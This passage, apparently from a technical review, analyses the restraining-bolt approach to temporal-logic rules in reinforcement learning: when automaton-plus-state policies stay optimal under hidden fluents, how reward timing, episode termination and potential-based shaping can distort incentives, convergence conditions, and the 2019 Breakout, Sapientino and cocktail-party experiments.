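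The drawback is that the agent learns h. This is harmless here, unlike at the party, because the agent saw A or B anyway and could have kept the information itself if its designer had given it a memory.

An owner who doesn't know which fluents matter can add ◇(Last ∧ f) with reward 0 for every fluent f. Once the automata have read their first configuration, q determines ℓ and the agent is in effect fully informed. But the bolt then needs a sensor for every fluent, so a fluent that is in L but has no sensor, like the one for music, can't go into a formula. Each added formula can also double the number of automaton states. De Giacomo and colleagues count a smaller state space to explore as one advantage of keeping the agent's features separate from the rule's, and that advantage disappears with many added formulas.

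The repair also shows that whether the pair (q, s) is Markov depends on which automaton represents the rule, as well as on the rule itself. A four-state automaton can record whether h has been true and whether g has been true, and accept whenever g has. It accepts exactly the traces that satisfy ◇g, as the minimal two-state automaton does, but only the four-state automaton gives a Markov product with the five-state world.

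At C, minimisation merges the traces through A and through B, because each satisfies ◇g as soon as g becomes true. But minimisation ignores how likely each continuation is, and going left makes g certain after A and impossible after B. When no fluents are hidden, the state of the world distinguishes the two traces, and the minimal automaton is the best choice. When some are hidden, the minimal automaton may discard information that the agent needs. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the minimal automaton for its uniqueness, which results from minimising without regard to the world's dynamics.

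Rewriting the formula to mention h doesn't help. The formula ◇g ∧ (◇h ∨ ¬◇h), for example, is equivalent to ◇g, so minimisation removes the extra states. The zero-reward pair survives because the bolt keeps a separate automaton for each formula. A programmer who combined the automata into one and merged all the states with the same rewards would delete the repair without noticing. Dean and Givan's algorithm, which adapts automata minimisation, would keep the repair when run on M′, because it merges triples only if the world behaves the same way from each of them.

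### Whether the agent faces a partially observable problem

Whether the fluents are hidden or, as Favorito argues, merely unused makes no difference to the learner. In the five-state world, a bolt with sensors for h and g computes the same q from ◇g as a bolt with a sensor for g alone, so a learner on (q, s) is limited to 0.405 with either.

Which fluents the bolt can sense does matter for the rule-giver. Because the bolt has sensors for the fluents in its formulas, it can compute q exactly. If neither the bolt nor the agent could sense g, the agent would have to estimate how far it had satisfied the rule, which is a harder problem. Similarly, only a bolt with a sensor for h can add ◇h as a repair. But being able to sense the fluents in the formulas doesn't make (q, s) Markov.

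The theory of POMDPs already contains a close relative of the independence condition. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, use a reward machine as a memory for an agent that sees only part of the world. They call the machine perfect if, for every history that any policy can produce,

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ),

where oₜ is the observation and xₜ the machine's state at step t. They prove that with a perfect machine, an optimal policy that uses only the current observation and machine state is optimal for the whole POMDP.

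Their machine reads only properties that the agent can itself detect, so the agent's observations determine the machine's next state. A bolt's automaton reads fluents that the agent can't detect, so q′ must be predicted along with s′. With this change, the definition requires that earlier pairs and actions never improve the prediction of the next pair. This is the property Sinha and Mahajan call P2, applied to (q, s).

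This property is weaker than the independence condition. Suppose a robot serves at a bar where a new customer steps up at every moment, and each customer is a minor with probability ½. Serving wine breaks the rule exactly when the customer is a minor, so the next q depends on a present fluent and the independence condition fails. But the robot can't learn anything about the current customer from its earlier observations. The chance that serving wine breaks the rule is therefore always ½, and (q, s) is Markov as far as the robot is concerned.

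Theorem 6, as De Giacomo and colleagues state it, is true under the weaker property. A policy on (q, s) is optimal among all policies that use the history of pairs, which is all the 2019 definition of a solution requires. The proof still fails, because the value of a pair depends on the present fluents. A robot that could see its customers' ages would also do better, which could not happen under the independence condition. Their argument that values don't depend on ℓ therefore needs the stronger property, and the five-state world has neither.

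Toro Icarte and colleagues also prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, where a belief state is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. The machine has one state for each belief. In the five-state world, a small machine is enough because the agent is certain about h from its first move on. If the robot instead received a slightly unreliable hint about a guest's age at every step, its beliefs could take infinitely many values. The theorem would then not provide a machine, but a bolt that sees the guest's age needs only one extra formula.

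Even the weaker property is more than an agent needs. Toro Icarte and colleagues show this with a world of three rooms and a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. They give three machines that all pay 1 for eating the cookie. The first provides no memory. The second is perfect and has four states, for no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room. The third has three states, which direct the agent to press the button, then try the blue room, then go to the green room.

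The three-state machine is not perfect, because it has no separate state for an agent that has seen the cookie in the blue room and left without eating it. But an optimal agent never does that, and the policies for the three states combine into an optimal policy for the whole task.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis on learning outside MDPs, identifies a weaker requirement for Q-learning. It traces the first convergence proof beyond MDPs to a 2006 result about grouping MDP states that have the same optimal values for every action. For the bolt, this means that the optimal value of each action in (q, s, ℓ) must not depend on ℓ. The updates to a given Q-value then have the same target on average, whatever the hidden fluents are, so how the agent explores does not affect the limit. The independence condition implies this property but is not necessary for it, because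 whether the optimal values are equal depends on the rewards as well as the dynamics.

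## What the theorem needs from the rewards

The independence condition concerns the probabilities in the Bellman equation. The rewards need conditions of their own, because the proof of Theorem 6 requires the reward for a step to be the same whatever the fluents are. The reward function R″, in which De Giacomo and colleagues add the bolt's rewards to the agent's own, contains four assumptions:

- The agent's own reward depends only on s, a and s′.
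- The bolt's reward depends only on the sequence of fluent configurations, and a finite automaton can recognise the sequences that earn it.
- The agent maximises the sum of the two rewards, with one discount factor for both.
- Each formula's reward rᵢ is a fixed number.

### What the assumptions rule out

One of the researchers' examples, Breakout, does not quite fit the assumption that the agent's reward depends only on s, a and s′. The agent earns a reward when it hits a brick, but its state contains only the paddle and the ball. In one version, it can also fire straight up from the paddle. A shot earns a reward only if a brick is left in the column above, and s, a and s′ do not determine whether one is. As long as the agent has kept the left-to-right rule, though, the automaton state q shows which columns it has finished, so q and the paddle's position determine whether a shot can hit.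 The proof would also work for an agent's reward of the form R(q, s, a, q′, s′), which covers this case. It would not work for a robot whose tips depend on a guest's age, unless q or s reveals the age.

The bolt can only use rules that a finite automaton can track. Suppose the host wants the robot to have handed out equal numbers of drinks and snacks. If the numbers are unlimited, the bolt has to store a difference that can grow without bound, which no finite automaton can do. At a party with 20 drinks and 20 snacks, 41 states are enough, one for each difference from −20 to 20. Reward machines have the same limit, and *Reward Machines* leaves tasks that need an external memory to future work.

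Adding the rewards lets the agent trade its own rewards against the bolt's. A host cannot use a bolt to allow one broken rule in a hundred evenings, because that limit is a condition on a probability and the bolt rewards single traces. The shared discount factor also matters. If the agent discounted its own rewards by 0.9 per step and the bolt's by 0.99, the bolt's rewards would gain relative weight over time. The best action in a pair (q, s) could then depend on the time, which the pair does not include.

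The rewards rᵢ may be negative, but they may not change during learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for adding rewards during training, describes a method that revises the reward function after each block of episodes if the agent's success rate is too low. Each revision gives the learner a new decision process, and the theorem covers only one at a time.

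### A reward at every step

The bolt gives rᵢ at every step that the automaton spends in an accepting state, so a rule-giver who thinks of r as a one-off reward can badly underestimate its total value. For example, suppose that ◇g has r = 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and g first becomes true at the third step. A single reward at that step would be worth 0.9² = 0.81. But the agent receives 1 again at every later step, which adds up to 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1 if the episode never ends. With γ = 0.999, the repetition multiplies the reward's value by 1,000 instead of 10.

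The 2019 definition of an NMRDP allows γ = 1. In that case, a policy that made g true and then continued forever would have an infinite return, however long it took to make g true.

Under the formula □¬p, "always not p", the agent receives rewards from the first step, before anyone can tell whether it will keep the rule. An agent that never makes p true collects discounted rewards of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One that makes p true at the third step keeps the 1.9 it has already collected.

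Favorito analyses a bolt that contains both kinds of formula, ◇a with reward 1 and □b with reward 2. The agent receives 2 per step at the start and 3 per step once a has been true. If b then fails, the agent still receives 1 per step for the rest of the episode. If b fails before a has been true, the agent receives nothing until it makes a true. So an agent that has reached its goal keeps collecting the reward for it, however it behaves afterwards.

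To give the reward only once, a rule-giver can replace ◇g with ¬g U (g ∧ Last), which is true only at the moment when g first becomes true.

Favorito also proposes a finer scheme that gives a formula four reward values, one each for when it is true but the agent could still break it, false but the agent could still satisfy it, permanently true, and permanently false. In a gridworld where the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, he uses −1 for every step on the way, 1 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling. The automaton's state determines which of the four cases applies, so the scheme needs no extra automaton states and meets the theorem's assumptions about rewards.

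### Done, and when to end an episode

With the fluent Done, a rule-giver can use the formula □¬p ∧ ◇Done to give a single reward at the end of the episode, only if p has never been true. With r = 1, γ = 0.9 and an episode of ten steps, the reward's discounted value at the start is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

With □¬p alone, the agent earns another reward at each step, so it gains by prolonging the episode. Adding ◇Done reverses this incentive, because discounting then makes it better to finish early. In the 2018 version, where the agent's stop action made Done true, De Giacomo and colleagues added ◇Done to every formula. There, an agent with no rewards of its own and the rule □¬p would do best to stop at once, since continuing would only delay the reward and risk breaking the rule.

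In their experiments, the four researchers ended an episode when the automaton reached an accepting state, when it could no longer reach one, or when the agent had taken the maximum number of actions. Ending at the first accepting state suits ◇g, because the agent then receives the reward exactly once, for a value of 0.81 in the example above. It doesn't suit □¬p, because the automaton is in an accepting state after one step unless the agent makes p true on its first move. After that one step, the episode ends with a reward, so the agent learns to keep the rule only that long. The version with Done avoids this, because its automaton cannot accept before the end.

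The party rule contains both kinds of requirement. Its automaton first accepts when every guest has had one drink and one snack. Before then, giving Anna a second drink makes the rule impossible to satisfy, so the robot learns not to. The episode ends after the last delivery, so the robot never experiences a party where everyone has been served and it should leave the remaining drinks alone.

Ending early can also give the agent a reason to put off satisfying the rule. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 from its own work at every step, the episode ends when it satisfies the rule, and γ = 0.9. Satisfying the rule now gives a total of 1 + r, while working forever without satisfying it gives a discounted total of 10. The robot will avoid satisfying the rule unless r is greater than 9.

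The limit on the number of actions causes a smaller problem for the theorem. Near the limit, the value of a pair (q, s) depends on how many actions remain, and neither q nor s contains that number.

### Rewarding progress through the automaton

In the corridor with the badge reader, a learner that starts with all its estimates at 0 gets no sign that visiting the reader is useful until it has gone on to the lab. Longer rules make this worse. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but a careless choice can change what the agent should do. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and earns 100 at its goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back bring a net gain of 1, so riding back and forth for ever earns more than reaching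 the goal. Something similar happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the start.

The slides present a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved that shaping is safe if the extra reward for a step from state x to state x′ has the form

F(x, x′) = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

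The function Φ, called the potential, assigns a number to every state. The agent gains potential when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves, so riding in circles no longer pays. Over n steps, all the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀).

If the process never ends, the first term shrinks to 0. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(x₀), so the ranking of policies does not change. The cancellation is arithmetic and does not require the world to be Markov in the agent's observations. Shaping therefore does not affect whether the independence condition holds, and it does not help the agent in the five-state world.

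For a bolt, the natural choice is a potential that depends only on q. In their 2018 version, De Giacomo and colleagues compute it automatically from the formula by building the automaton and giving each state a potential that falls with its distance from the nearest accepting state. The shaping reward is positive when a step brings the automaton closer to acceptance and negative when a step takes it further away. They state in Theorem 7 that this shaping preserves optimal and near-optimal policies. The theorem also covers a version that builds the automaton during learning and recomputes the potentials as new states appear.

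Take the corridor with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0 for q0 and 0.5 for q1. The episode ends in q2, and the potential there can be either 0 or 1. On the path left, right, right, the shaping rewards are:

| Action | Automaton | Shaping reward if Φ(q2) = 0 | Shaping reward if Φ(q2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | q0 to q1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| right | stays in q1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| right | q1 to q2 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
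| Discounted sum | | 0 | 0.729 |

With a terminal potential of 0, the agent receives 0.45 as soon as it reaches the reader and loses all of it by the time it enters the lab. It still learns faster than without shaping. The estimate for going left from the start rises to 0.45 after the first move, whereas in the run without shaping it stayed at 0 until the third episode.

With a terminal potential of 1, the agent keeps 0.9³ = 0.729 in shaping rewards. Suppose the lab's owner has set r to 0, so the only other reward is the agent's own reward of 1 for entering the lab. Going straight there is worth 1 and the detour is worth 0.81, so the best policy skips the reader. The shaping rewards raise the detour to 1.539 and add nothing to the direct route, which ends in q0. The agent therefore learns to take the detour, even though r gives it no reward for doing so.

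Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traces the problem to the term γⁿΦ(xₙ), which no longer vanishes when episodes end. His example has two final states, one with reward 0 and potential 1,000 and the other with reward 100 and potential 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first gives a shaped reward of 1,000γ, and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with reward 0 whenever γ is above about 0.1. He solves the problem by setting the potential to 0 at whatever state an episode ends in, even if it ends there only because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

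The proof of Theorem 7 cites Grześ, but the potential that De Giacomo and colleagues describe is highest at the accepting states, where successful episodes end. The theorem is true only if the bolt replaces that value with 0 at the end of the episode.

Setting the potential to 0 at the accepting state is not enough either. With potentials of −2 for q0, −1 for q1 and 0 for q2, an agent that enters the lab without a badge ends its episode in q0 and has a shaped return of 1 − 0.9 × 2 + 2 = 1.2. The detour with r = 0 has a shaped return of 0.81 + 2 = 2.81. The detour again has the higher return, because its episode ends at a potential of 0 and the other ends at −2.

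*Reward Machines* calculates potentials differently. It treats the machine itself as a small decision process in which every transition is available as an action, and sets each state's potential to the negative of its best achievable value. For the lab rule this gives −0.9 for q0, −1 for q1 and 0 at the end. Entering the lab without a badge then brings a shaping reward of 0.9, which seems to reward breaking the rule. But the correct route earns 0.1 on the way back from the reader and 1 at the lab, which also total 0.9 when discounted to the start, so the shaping does not change the comparison between the routes.

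The formula for F also contains the agent's discount factor, γ. De Giacomo and colleagues write that a bolt needs only the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards, but a bolt that shapes them also needs the exact value of γ. If the bolt used 1 where the agent uses 0.9, the shaping rewards on the corridor path would be 0.5, 0 and −0.5, with a discounted sum of 0.095. For r = 0.2, this would raise the value of the detour from 0.972, which is less than that of the direct route, to 1.067.

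Sometimes a designer may want to keep the terminal potentials. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), a team that includes all four inventors of the bolt, do this in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* for tasks with a reward only at the goal. If every ending in such a task has potential 0, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. With the potentials left in place, they run two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, and the other learns from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. This requires an algorithm that can learn about one policy while the agent follows another, such as Q-learning. The 2019 experiments used a form of Sarsa, which learns about the policy it follows.

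### Optimal policies that break the rule

An optimal policy has the highest total reward but may not satisfy the formula. In the corridor, the optimal policy uses the badge reader only if r is above about 0.235.

Raising r does not always help. Suppose an agent has two ways to satisfy ◇g. The quick way works at the first step with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the episode in failure. The slow way always works, but only at the fourth step. With γ = 0.9 and one reward per episode, the quick way is worth 0.8r and the slow way 0.9³r = 0.729r, so the optimal agent fails in one episode out of five, however large r is. With a discount factor of 0.999 it would choose the slow way, which is then worth about 0.997r, but the bolt's owner does not control the discount factor.

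Rewards at every step can also mean that the agent loses little by breaking a rule near the end of an episode. Suppose the rule is □¬p with r = 1, and the agent can earn 2 on the last step by making p true. It has already collected the rewards for the earlier steps, so it gives up 1 and gains 2. With the formula □¬p ∧ ◇Done and a single reward of 10, it would give up 10 by breaking the rule then.

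Some methods deliberately separate the two aims. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) uses a formula only as advice, in tasks where the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. The formula determines the shaping rewards, but the agent can still recover the policy that is optimal for its original rewards, even if that policy violates the formula. A bolt with r = 0 and correctly shaped rewards would act in the same way, since its formula would speed up learning without changing the optimal policy.

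De Giacomo and colleagues have described the connection between optimality and satisfaction in different ways. The guarantee of satisfaction in their 2018 version is false in general, as the corridor with a small r shows. In the implementation section of their 2019 paper, they say that a policy computed with enough training will, in general, satisfy the bolt's specifications, but they withdraw this in the conclusion with the remark about teaching pigs to fly.

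A policy can also satisfy the rule without being optimal. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers set time limits long enough that the learner always found a policy consistent with the bolt's rule, but they note that these policies were in general not optimal. For example, a Breakout agent might clear the columns from left to right, as the rule requires, but waste moves, which makes its policy worse than the optimal one the theorem guarantees.

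## Learning the policy, and the runs reported in 2019

Where the theorem holds, some policy with one action per pair (q, s) is optimal, but the theorem does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that policy. De Giacomo and colleagues recommend Q-learning or Sarsa for finding it. Both algorithms are proven to converge under certain conditions, but the 2019 runs did not meet all of them.

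### When the estimates converge

Suppose that the independence condition holds, so that (q, s) is Markov. Q-learning's estimates then converge to the optimal values with probability 1, provided that:

- the learner keeps a separate estimate in a table for every pair and action;
- it tries every action in every pair infinitely often;
- the rewards have finite variance;
- for each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares do not.

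A step size of 1/n at the n-th update of an entry meets the last condition, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. A constant step size of 0.1 does not meet it, and in a world with any randomness the estimates would keep fluctuating. As long as the conditions hold, the agent can explore in any way, even by choosing its actions at random forever.

Sarsa needs a further condition, because it estimates the values of the policy it follows. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved that Sarsa converges to the optimal values if, in addition, exploration fades out so that in the limit the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. One schedule that works is to explore with probability c/n, where c is between 0 and 1 and n is the number of visits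 to the current state.

For an agent with a bolt, n has to count visits to the pair. Suppose the corridor agent has been in cell 1 a thousand times before it first uses the badge reader. If n counted visits to the cell alone, the agent would return to cell 1 with q1 and hardly explore, although it has never been in that pair before.

The proof also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other. The corridor's automaton never returns from q1 to q0, so the assumption is false within one episode. Restarting the automaton with each new episode solves the problem.

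### What constant exploration does

The 2019 learner chose its action at random on one step in five throughout training. Sarsa's estimates therefore describe a policy that includes those random steps, and the best action under that policy may differ from the best action without exploration. Singh and colleagues' 2000 paper shows this with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. In one state, the two actions are worth 75.8 and 74.9 without exploration. If the agent explores half of the time, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, because the first action leads towards a state where a random move greatly reduces the return.

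The same effect can make an agent ignore a bolt. In the corridor, let γ be 0.9 and the bolt's reward 0.25. The detour by way of the reader is worth 0.81 × 1.25 = 1.0125, and going straight to the lab is worth 1, so the optimal policy uses the reader. Now let the agent choose at random on one step in five. With two actions, it makes the wrong move one time in ten. Write x for its value in cell 1 after using the reader, and y for its value at the reader:

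x = 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 0.9y

y = 0.9 × 0.9x + 0.1 × 0.9y

This gives x ≈ 1.223 and y ≈ 1.089, so going left from the start is worth 0.9y ≈ 0.98. The greedy policy from Sarsa's table therefore enters the lab without a badge. Q-learning with the same exploration would learn a value of 1.0125 for going left, and its greedy policy would use the reader.

With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the 2019 runs, this reversal happens only for bolt rewards between about 0.0020 and 0.0023, so it hardly matters in a corridor. It matters more in tasks where one slip breaks the rule permanently.

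The 2019 learner also used a version of Sarsa that the 2000 proof does not cover. The n-step version, with n = 100, moves the estimate towards

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹⁹r₉₉ + γ¹⁰⁰Q(x₁₀₀, a₁₀₀),

where x₁₀₀ and a₁₀₀ are the pair and the action a hundred steps later. In an episode with fewer than a hundred steps left, the target is just the sum of the discounted rewards that followed, with no other estimate in it. This turns out to be relevant to Breakout.

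### How the table grows

The table has |Q₁| × … × |Qₘ| × |S| × |A| entries. At the party, each guest can have had nothing, a drink, a snack or both, so two guests need 4² = 16 automaton states, plus one for a broken rule. Ten guests need more than a million. A tabular learner doesn't transfer what it learns in one automaton state to another, so the robot has to learn the way to table 4 separately for each combination of deliveries already made.

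Another of the 2019 domains is Sapientino, an educational game in which a small robot moves on a grid of 5 by 7 cells. Seven colours have three cells each, and the robot beeps to mark a visit. One rule requires it to visit all three cells of each colour, with the colours in a fixed order. The automaton must record which cells of the current colour the robot has visited, so it needs 7 states per colour, or 49 before the task is finished. A robot that must turn to change direction has 35 × 4 = 140 combinations of position and heading, and five actions including the beep. This gives 700 table entries without the bolt and 34,300 with it.

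Relaxing this rule makes the table larger. If the robot may choose the order of the colours, as long as it finishes one before starting another, the automaton must also keep track of which colours are done. It then needs 2,815 states before completion, and the table has nearly two million entries.

The bolt also increases learning time. Littman (2006) and his co-authors proposed Delayed Q-learning and proved that, for a fixed accuracy and discount factor, the number of steps on which it falls short of near-optimal behaviour is at most roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. For the Sapientino rule, the bolt multiplies that bound by 49.

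In his master's thesis, *Symbol Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning agents for non-Markovian rewards* (2020), which De Giacomo supervised, Cipollone rejects a separate neural network for each automaton state because the networks for rarely visited states would get too little training. He instead uses one network in which all automaton states share every layer except the last, which has a separate set of outputs for each state. The convergence theorems for tabular learning do not cover such a network.

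### The 2019 set-up and results

De Giacomo and colleagues ran three separate programs. A simulator computed what happened after each action, a bolt process read the simulator's state through virtual sensors, and a learner chose the next action. In the 2018 version, the learner's whole state was a pair of integers, one for s and one for q. The bolt used reward shaping to speed up learning. All of the code was single-threaded Python. The team planned to learn in simulation and then run the finished policy on a real robot, so the simulator had to reproduce everything relevant to the rule.

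| Domain | Agent | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | moves and fires | 5 minutes | learned to clear columns from left to right |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | moves only | 1 hour | learned to clear columns from left to right |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour | moves in any direction | 3 minutes | score 14 |
| Sapientino, three cells per colour | turns and drives | 1 hour | score 21 |
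| Cocktail party, two guests | moves, grasps and delivers | 3 minutes | score 4, after about 1 minute |

The Sapientino and party scores are the highest possible, since the maximum is two or three cells for each of seven colours in Sapientino, and a drink and a snack for each of two guests at the party. The researchers also moved the Sapientino agent to a Minecraft-like game with ten tasks. In the 2018 version, they let it learn for 5 minutes if it could move in any direction and for 15 if it had to turn. Favorito later repeated Breakout and Sapientino with automata he had extracted from recorded games, and reports similar results without giving figures.

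The scores count correct visits, deliveries and columns, so a robot that wanders round the grid before each beep scores 14, the same as one that takes the shortest route. The plotted score is that of the best policy found so far, measured in runs with exploration switched off, so it can't show whether a later policy was worse.

De Giacomo and colleagues set the time limits to ensure a policy that keeps the rule, but not necessarily an optimal one, so the running times are more informative than the fact that the runs succeeded. The runs show that an ordinary learner, using only q, s and the rewards, can quickly find a policy that keeps the rule. This is useful, but it is a different claim from Theorem 6.

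Testing the theorem would require a second learner that also receives the fluents. If the best policy on (q, s) is as good as the best on (q, s, ℓ), the two learners should reach the same return, though perhaps not equally fast. The 2019 paper has no such learner and doesn't compute the optimal return for any domain. Computing it would have been easy for Sapientino, since a computer can quickly find an exact solution to a decision process with 34,300 entries.

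### Which domains meet the independence condition

The paper does not check whether the domains satisfy the independence condition. The answers here are inferences from the rules of each game, not measurements from the runs.

Sapientino meets this condition. The bolt has one fluent for a beep on the last step and one for the colour of the current cell. The last action determines the first and the robot's position determines the second, so once the robot's position and action are known, the current fluents don't help predict the next ones. As long as the colours stay in the same cells from game to game, a learner that sees them has no long-run advantage over one that doesn't.

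The party meets this condition if the same guests sit in the same places every time, which is consistent with the simulation, where positions are known and predefined. The robot's location then determines which guest is in front of it and whether that guest is a minor. The automaton state records who has already had a drink or a snack until the robot breaks the rule, which ends the episode. If new guests came each evening, the robot's location would no longer determine whether a guest is a minor, and the condition would fail.

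Breakout doesn't meet this condition because the agent doesn't observe the bricks. For the agent that fires, the automaton needs to record only how many columns are finished, so q does not show how many bricks remain in the current one. With the same pair and the same action, the next hit finishes the column and changes q if one brick is left, but not if three are left.

The version without firing also violates the 2019 paper's stated assumption that the agent state s is Markov by itself. The ball bounces back where it meets a brick and flies on where the brick has gone, so its next position and direction, which are part of s, depend on fluents the agent can't observe. The missing information persists because a brick that has gone stays gone for the rest of the game.

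A bolt for this rule can fix that only if its automata track the bricks. Cipollone notes more generally that the automaton state can make rewards Markov, but that a bolt cannot reproduce the full dynamics of a partially observable world.

The convergence theorems for Markov pairs therefore do not apply to Breakout. Q-learning can still converge on non-Markov pairs, but the results that show this, including one by Sinha and Mahajan, assume that the agent explores with one fixed policy. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) extends them to a learner that cycles through a separate table for each time step in a repeating period. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) covers a learner that adds a term to encourage exploration. The 2019 agent changed its policy as its estimates changed, so these results don't apply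 to it either.

Still, it learned to clear the columns in order, probably because the bricks affect the best action much less than they affect the next pair. While the third column is the next to finish, an agent that can fire should stand under it and fire, whether one brick is left or four. The value of the pair changes with the number of bricks, contrary to the key step in the published proof, but the best action hardly changes. When the agent plays with the ball, it observes each bounce as soon as it happens and usually has time to move the paddle.

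The long updates probably helped as well. With n = 100, an estimate rests mostly on rewards the agent actually received, which avoids much of the trouble that one-step updates have with hidden information. If every game starts the same way and the ball moves without randomness, an agent with a fixed policy always sees the same sequence of pairs. It can then more or less memorize a successful game, as long as no pair in the sequence needs two different actions. The published runs do not distinguish between these explanations.

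The agent that fires probably loses some discounted reward by not seeing the bricks, because it earns its own reward for each hit and discounting makes early hits worth more. If the paddle starts in the middle, an agent that could count bricks would shoot at the columns it passes on its way left and leave one brick in each, which the rule allows. An agent with one fixed action per pair cannot count its shots and has to leave those bricks for later. With γ = 0.999 the difference would be small.

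A wall of 4 × 6 bricks has 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, configurations, too many for a practical table that includes the fluents. A wall of 2 × 3 bricks has only 64, so one could run both learners on it and measure how much the agent loses.

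## Later work that changes the automaton or the timing

Later papers still have the agent add an automaton state to its own state, as the bolt does, but they change when the automaton reads the world, where it comes from, or what it has to store. Each change affects whether a policy on (q, s) is still optimal.

### Rules with their own clock

In the 2019 setting, the bolt reads a fluent configuration after every agent action. Favorito points out that this makes the operator ○, "next", very hard to use, because it means "after the agent's next action". For example, the lab owner cannot write ◇(badge ∧ ○lab) for "badge, then lab", because the agent has to cross cell 1 on the way, where the lab fluent is false.

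*Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi) adds a clock that selects the moments that count for the rule. The clock is a function that assigns 1 (a tick) or 0 to every sequence of configurations. The bolt drops each configuration at which the clock does not tick and evaluates the rule on the rest. If the lab owner's clock ticks whenever *badge* or *lab* is true, the trace "badge, none, lab" becomes "badge, lab", which satisfies ◇(badge ∧ ○lab).

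A clock can depend on the whole trace so far, so it can also tick at every second step. The rule that the robot must report to the host at every second step, which LTLf cannot express, then becomes □report, but the clock itself must be defined in LDLf or by an automaton.

The clock and the rule are both finite machines, and the construction combines them into one machine whose states are pairs (q_c, q_r). The clock part q_c moves on every configuration. If the clock ticks, the rule part q_r also moves and the machine gives its reward. Otherwise q_r stays where it is and the reward is 0. The combined machine has at most the product of the two machines' state counts, so a program can build it in polynomial time.

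In their small example, the rule machine gives a reward of 1 the first time b is true, and the clock has a single state and ticks whenever a is true. The combined machine has two states and moves from one to the other, giving a reward of 1, when a and b are both true.

| Step | True fluents | Clock | Has b counted yet? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | no tick | no | 0 |
| 2 | a | tick | no | 0 |
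| 3 | a, b | tick | yes | 1 |
| 4 | b | no tick | yes | 0 |

Without the clock, the reward would come at step 1. Discounting still counts the agent's steps, not ticks, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the reward at step 3 is worth 0.81. This keeps the single discount factor that the theorem requires.

Writing the clock into the formula by hand is error-prone, as another of their examples shows. The rule is ○p, and the clock ticks whenever a fluent c is true, so p must be true at the second tick. They offer ¬c U (c ∧ ○(¬c U (p ∧ c))) as an equivalent formula without a clock. Once this formula is true, it stays true at every later step, whereas the clocked rule gives a reward only at ticks. If c is true at one step in ten, the formula gives the reward about ten times as often. Adding "∧ ◇(c ∧ Last)" restricts the reward to ticks. Automatic translation is possible but involves three exponential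 blow-ups for LDLf and four for LTLf. The combined machine makes this translation unnecessary.

The clock lets the bolt ignore some readings, but the bolt still takes one at every step. The introduction describes a clock that reads the agent's features, but in the formal definition it reads fluents, one configuration per action. The model doesn't cover a face-recognition service that answers three steps late, because the agent would then act on an outdated q.

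### Whether clocked policies may see the fluents

A solution to the clocked problem is the best policy of the form (S × L)* → A, which may use every fluent and the whole history. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the agent can find it by learning on triples of agent state, fluent configuration and combined machine state. This follows from the result for fully observed rewards. In Theorem 3 they drop the fluents and claim that a policy on the agent state and the machine state is still optimal. The proof sketch refers to the marginalisation in the 2019 proof, so it has the same gap.

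The claim is also stronger than the one from 2019, which compares a policy on (q, s) only with others that have no access to the fluents. Suppose the clock ticks at every step, and each step brings a new customer to the bar, who is a minor with probability ½. The robot earns a reward of 1 for serving wine to an adult or juice to a minor. A robot that sees ages earns 1 every time, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. A robot that sees only (q, s) is right half of the time, for a value of 5, and remembering earlier customers doesn't help. So a value of 5 is optimal by the 2019 definition, although the optimum by the clocked definition is 10.

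Theorem 3 is true if the independence condition holds with the combined machine state in place of q, because the corrected theorem also covers policies that see every fluent. Adding a clock can break this condition. Suppose the corridor's power is on throughout half of all episodes and off throughout the rest, and the lab owner's clock ticks only when the power is on. Whether a visit to cell 0 changes the machine state then depends on the power, a lasting fluent that the agent can't observe.

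A clock can also help if its state records a fluent that matters. The agent receives that state as part of the combined state, so the clock has the same effect as a zero-reward formula. In the five-state world, a clock that ticks at every step but has separate states for "h has been true" and "h has not been true yet" restores the value of 0.81, unless someone minimises the combined machine.

### Bolts learned from an expert's runs

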